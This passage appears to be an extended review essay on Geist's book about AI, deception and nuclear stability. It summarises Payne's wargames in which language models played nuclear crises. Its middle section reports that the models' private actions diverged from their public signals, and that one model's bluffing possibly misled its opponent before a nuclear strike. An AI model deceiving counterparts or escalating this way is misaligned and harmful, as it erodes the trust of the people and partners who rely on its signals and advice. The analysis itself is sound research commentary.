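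In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of these actions, without numbers. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40.

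Payne found large differences between the models. The win rates below leave out games against themselves.

| Model | Won, no deadline | Won, deadline | Reached tactical nuclear level | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

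No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a game it was losing, it chose a limited nuclear strike on the grounds that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

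The study became famous for the figure of 95%, the share of games in which, by Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. His paper gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) mentions signalling in its headline and tactical use in a quotation from Payne. Both can be true, but neither means that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or more severe actions in at most 11% of its moves. The count of tactical use may also be slightly too high, because it includes all actions ranked as more severe, two of which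 are threats in which nobody fires a weapon.

The rules favoured escalation. Whichever side took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The briefings often described backing down as a disaster, and one described "decisive nuclear action" as necessary for survival. Payne also added accidents, so that once a player reached the nuclear rungs, each move had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three rungs more severe. There were 46 accidents, according to the critique. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

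Claude's perfect record in games without deadlines is weak support for Geist's fear that ruthlessness succeeds, because Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Claude usually did what it had signalled when stakes were low, but went further than it had signalled once nuclear weapons were involved. The study does show that models can pursue such a strategy without instructions to deceive.

Two episodes are more relevant to AI advice. In one scenario, both sides received intelligence that the other was about to launch a nuclear first strike. Claude pointed out significant gaps in the intelligence and began by pulling back its forces. In one game, Gemini believed the warning and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. In another scenario, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns mostly doing less than it had threatened, and Gemini came to treat its warnings as bluffs. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of nuclear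 strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne cannot tell whether GPT-5.2 had meant to mislead Gemini, but the result was much like the false precedent that Geist and Lohn described.

Critics also dispute what the games can show about real crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between language models are informative only about language models. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because the classic texts of nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been written about accepting defeat. Their argument is a good reason not to predict human behaviour from the study, but it matters less for AI advisers, since an adviser built on such a model might well have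 the same bias.

Payne says that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding. Each scenario either always had a deadline or never did, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research which found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changes what models decide. It also cites Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. If a change of language can change the advice, an AI adviser may mislead its own side even when no enemy is trying to deceive it.

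### What human control covers

AI Frontiers doubts that AI advice will matter at the moment of decision, because politicians are confident in their own judgement and would not follow a machine against it, least of all on the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions.

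This argument is convincing about launch but less so about advice, because an adviser can influence a leader who would never knowingly defer to it. In Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". A president may reject a recommendation and still rely on software to choose which reports to read first.

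Official commitments are clearest about the final decision. The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi stressed the need for humans, not AI, to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American promise is broader than this joint statement because it also covers actions that inform the decision. Britain promises human political control of its nuclear weapons, and France has endorsed wording similar to America's.

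*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* shows how little such wording may require. A fully automated chain could turn satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human would still make the decision, so the arrangement would technically meet the commitment, but the leader would have no other information with which to judge the advice. People also tend to defer too readily to computers, a habit called automation bias. The article argues that phrases such as "meaningful human control" are better, because governments that use them must at least say what the human is supposed to do. A treaty to enforce this would be very hard to verify, because satellites can photograph missile silos, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running.

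## How the book's view of nuclear stability has been received

Geist does not conclude that AI will make nuclear deterrence safe. If deception works well enough to protect second-strike forces, it also stops governments from judging how strong their rivals are, which may make them feel less secure. The book calls this condition a "deception-dominant world", a term Geist and Blumenthal used in 2019.

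### A balance that nobody can measure

Scholars of international relations often ask whether the weapons of a period favour attack or defence. If attack is easier, a government that expects war does better to strike first, and weapons it buys for protection frighten its neighbours. Governments can wait more safely if defence is easier. In both cases, they can roughly assess their strategic position.

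Deception does not fit on this scale because, according to Geist and Blumenthal, it sometimes helps attackers and sometimes defenders. It can make an attacker aim at the wrong place, but it gives no protection from strikes that hit. They therefore thought AI might leave countries unable to tell whether attack or defence has the advantage. They predicted a "more jittery world", with more vigilance, more spending and more fatigue from staying ready. States would feel insecure even if their own surveillance worked well, because they would be aware that the enemy could be hiding things they didn't know about.

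The three parts of strategic stability that Geist and Lohn distinguished would probably fare differently in such a world. Suppose analysts can see 1,000 objects that look like mobile launchers, but know only that between 100 and 400 of them are real. A general planning a disarming strike would have to destroy all 1,000, which would make a first strike less attractive. But an official deciding how many missiles to build might assume that the rival has 400, which would make an arms race more likely. The effect in a crisis is harder to predict, because leaders can wait if they trust their own hiding places, but may assume the worst if they see unexplained movements.

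Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet missile force and American politicians warned of a "missile gap". The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it was well ahead. In a deception-dominant world, photographs might not be enough to show which side was ahead.

Governments could try to calm such fears by showing each other their forces. Geist and Blumenthal doubted that this would work even if both sides were sincere, because neither could rule out a high-tech "Potemkin village", a false front built to impress visitors. In an invented example, an observer thinks it 70% likely that a rival is honest, and the rival then puts on a display that any honest country could give. If a dishonest country could fake the display only 10% of the time, the observer's confidence should rise to about 96%. If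 AI lets a dishonest country fake it 90% of the time, confidence should rise only to 72%, so an honest country would gain little from being open.

How far this applies depends on the kind of display. The 2019 essay was mainly about fooling sensors, and an inspector who can walk up to a missile is harder to fool than a satellite. Inspections might therefore keep much of their value, though an inspector who has counted the missiles at one base cannot rule out others hidden elsewhere.

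Geist argues for "tempered optimism", more as an attitude to adopt than as a forecast that all will be well. When Scott Simon asked about this in the KBIA interview, Geist replied that unjustified pessimism helps nobody. He wanted people to take the risks seriously without falling into "utter fatalism", to hedge against known threats, and to make policies that would also hold up against threats they were not yet taking seriously. Earlier in the interview, he had called AI's potential for deception the key development to worry about, because generative AI was making it more apparent.

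### Changing how an enemy reads the evidence

Strategists usually say that a country can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate or by convincing the attacker that the attack would fail. Both methods target the attacker's estimate of what it would gain and lose. Geist's "reconstructivism", as Çise Karadeniz explains it in a 2025 review for Insight Turkey, would instead target the values and assumptions with which a government interprets what it sees. Deterrence would become more psychological and less mechanical than it was in the Cold War.

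The practical method is "engineered multistability", in which a state would arrange its forces and signals so that the enemy's sensor readings supported several conflicting explanations, none of which the enemy could quickly confirm or reject. In cognitive science, a multistable picture is one that people can see in more than one way, such as a line drawing of a cube whose front and back faces seem to switch places. The AI-generated picture in the 2019 essay was slightly different because it made no sense at all, while a multistable scene has too many plausible interpretations.

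Suppose twenty large trucks leave a missile base at night. They could be launchers dispersing for safety, an exercise, or decoys meant to draw attention away from another base. An enemy that can't tell which has good reason not to attack, because it doesn't know where the weapons are. But the trucks could also be preparing to fire, and a frightened government might attack first because of that possibility. A state using this method would have to hide where its weapons are without making its enemy unsure of what it intends to do with them, even though the same trucks create both kinds of uncertainty.

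Karadeniz quotes Geist as predicting that states will have to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". This is also risky in a crisis, because some of the satellites and radars that an enemy would use to find launchers may also help it confirm that no attack is coming, so blinding them could look like the first step of a war. Karadeniz mostly paraphrases Geist on reconstructivism and multistability, and the emphasis on psychology may be partly the reviewer's own. Karadeniz also presents the deception-dominant world chiefly as one in which hiding brings an advantage, whereas Geist and Blumenthal defined it as one in which the balance cannot be measured.

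### What the reviewers thought

Lin calls the book "required reading for every strategic analyst", mainly because it seems to be the only published work outside the technical literature to connect battlefield awareness with theoretical computer science. He thinks strategic analysts should know the limits that complexity theory describes as well as they know Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster chips. They may be tempted to assume that this trend will solve any computing problem. He also found the book funny and well written, though densely argued.

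Lin has technical reservations, chiefly that worst-case results may not apply to every battlefield, but he clearly prefers Geist's view to that of analysts such as James Johnson, who expect AI to expose mobile nuclear forces. He writes almost entirely about whether an attacker could find those forces and says little about how governments would behave in a deception-dominant world, so his praise is weak evidence for that part of the argument.

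Lin's later work is gloomier about stability. In 2026 he and Harold Trinkunas introduced a set of essays on emerging technologies whose contributors they described as "collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term". Trinkunas and Lin wrote that governments might respond to new threats against their nuclear forces by planning to launch on warning, lowering the threshold for nuclear use, or giving commanders in the field advance authority to fire. This is compatible with Lin's praise for Geist, because a government could take all these steps in response to a threat that turned out to be small.

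Oxford University Press quotes two other reviews in its publicity for the book. Simon Ings, in New Scientist, emphasises that fakery is cheap and effective, and describes a future that favours neither side but helps "those who seek to confound". His description is close to the 2019 definition. Brock Sargent, in H-Net Reviews, praises Geist for making complex ideas accessible to the average reader while keeping the more detailed explanations in appendices. Publishers choose flattering extracts, so Ings and Sargent may also have had objections.

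Karadeniz is the most critical of the four, though still calls the book "a seminal work", and complains that Geist pays too little attention to non-Western perspectives and to regions such as South Asia and the Middle East. This gap matters for Geist's view of stability but not for his argument about computing, since matching unlabelled reports is no easier in one country than in another. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their leaders would have only minutes to interpret an ambiguous warning, and a poorer country may not be able to afford many convincing decoys. Reconstructivism makes the gap more serious, because reshaping how a rival interprets the world requires much more knowledge of its history and politics than threatening retaliation does.

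Karadeniz also notes that the book gives no specific recommendations on crisis management, arms control or international norms. The review acknowledges that Geist was trying to encourage strategic creativity, not prescribe policy, so it would be unfair to say he failed at what he set out to do. But he told Simon that governments should hedge sensibly and make robust policies, and a reader could reasonably ask what that would involve if neither side can trust what the other shows it. The RAND report that he and his colleagues published in January 2026 recommends using AI for deception, but this is advice on how the American military could do well in the contest, not on how to make the contest safer.

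### Deterrence and the value of information

Erica Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a state with superintelligent AI could disarm or dominate its rivals. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the great powers deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. Lonergan presents Geist as more cautious, because he expects AI to thicken the fog of war and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

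That is a fair account of half of Geist's argument, but it leaves out his expectation that states would feel less secure even though their weapons were safe. The contrast is also sharper than Lonergan makes it. If AI cannot be relied on to find hidden weapons, a rival's lead in AI is less alarming, and the case for sabotaging its data centres is weaker. Widespread deception would also make sabotage harder to organise, since a government has to know how far a rival's project has got before deciding to attack it. Lonergan doubts that anyone could agree on reliable signs that a rival was near the threshold, though she thinks threats against data centres, power supplies and access to chips might have some effect.

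She disagrees with Geist mainly about information. She calls opacity, which she links closely to deception, a "fundamental confounder of deterrence", because governments have to judge each other's abilities and intentions. In her view, deterrence would become more effective if reliable AI algorithms gave them better information about both. Geist's argument depends on some ignorance being useful. The two positions are compatible as long as a rival knows that the weapons exist and that their owner would use them, but does not know where they are. However, deception tends to obscure all three. For example, decoys that conceal 100 launchers also make it hard to tell whether there are 100 or 400.

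### Confidence and risky uses of AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) mentions Geist's book only in a footnote but makes an argument that bears directly on it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who directs Perry World House, argues that a government confident in its second-strike force has little reason to accept an unreliable AI system merely because it is fast or can stay on patrol for months, while a government that fears losing its weapons might take the risk. He thinks this may be why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of the nuclear system, and he expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could have a related cause, since Russia relies more on nuclear weapons to offset its weaker conventional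 forces. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test the idea.

Better deception would make a country's launchers safer but might not make its leaders more confident, because they could not be sure their decoys were fooling the enemy until an attack came. If Horowitz is right that confidence drives these choices, a country with well-hidden weapons might still automate its response out of fear. He also defines strategic stability partly as countries perceiving a stable balance of power. By that definition, a deception-dominant world could hardly be stable, even if no country could carry out a successful first strike.

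Horowitz is more hopeful than Geist that people can learn how much to trust a new technology. He describes a cycle in which they first trust it too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. American forces using the Patriot air defence system in 2003 trusted its identification of targets too readily and fired on friendly aircraft. Union generals in the American Civil War made the opposite mistake, preferring muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loaders were already mature. The final stage comes with experience, but nobody has experience of using a tracking system in a nuclear war. Geist's argument also implies that experience can mislead, because an enemy with new decoys can change how well the system works, and users may learn to trust it just before it becomes unreliable.

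To reduce the danger, Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Countries would share information about the systems they deploy and warn each other about accidents. This would require less trust than a full account of their arsenals, but some trust would still be needed. Horowitz points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that it is difficult to show that a software accident was an accident. He also thinks the countries least sure of their second-strike forces may be the least willing to sign a separate proposed agreement to keep humans in charge of every launch.

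### Danger without a disarming strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment agree with Geist that nuclear weapons will probably remain hard to find. They argued this in a *Foreign Affairs* article and discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast 80,000 Hours in November 2025. They rely mainly on physics and countermeasures, whereas Geist also draws on complexity theory. Seawater blocks radar, so navies generally have to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of ocean. This is getting harder because the oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. A navy can also make the search harder by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

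An attacker would also have to succeed almost completely, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The probability of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives. Lalwani adds that nobody can test such an attack in advance. A president whose advisers said that AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon might well not believe them, and would have to be sure that the system had overcome every Chinese countermeasure.

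Even so, both think AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous while deterrence holds. Rodriguez's summary of the interview lists arms races, riskier military postures and very short response times. In a crisis, for instance, a government might destroy a rival's satellites that were watching its launchers, which could help protect its weapons but would also alarm the rival. Geist worries more about what governments cannot see, while Lalwani and Winter-Levy worry more about what governments fear their rivals can see. The two fears lead to much the same behaviour, and one government could easily have both.

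Lalwani and Winter-Levy also discuss threats that decoys would do little to stop. An attacker might disable the networks that carry launch orders, so that even perfectly hidden launchers could not retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever missiles survived a first strike. According to Rodriguez's summary, cyber attack may be the most plausible of these threats. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from an AI-targeted strike, but the digital networks that connect it to the weapons may be vulnerable.

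Winter-Levy takes temporary vulnerability more seriously than Lin does. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy thinks AI could create similar periods of vulnerability if it improves faster than the threatened states can adapt. Those states would notice if a rival filled the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it got much better at analysing data it already collected. States cannot respond to a breakthrough they do not know about, which is a serious problem for Lin's argument that they will protect themselves.

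Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could undo mutual assured destruction. Winter-Levy accepts that very fast progress would make windows of vulnerability more dangerous, but expects some obstacles to remain. The leading state would still have to test its systems, change its military doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without provoking its rival to strike first. He also notes that the United States did not use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to attack the Soviet Union. That restraint did not reassure the Soviet government enough to go without its own bomb, and similar restraint would probably not reassure a state that discovered its submarines were exposed.
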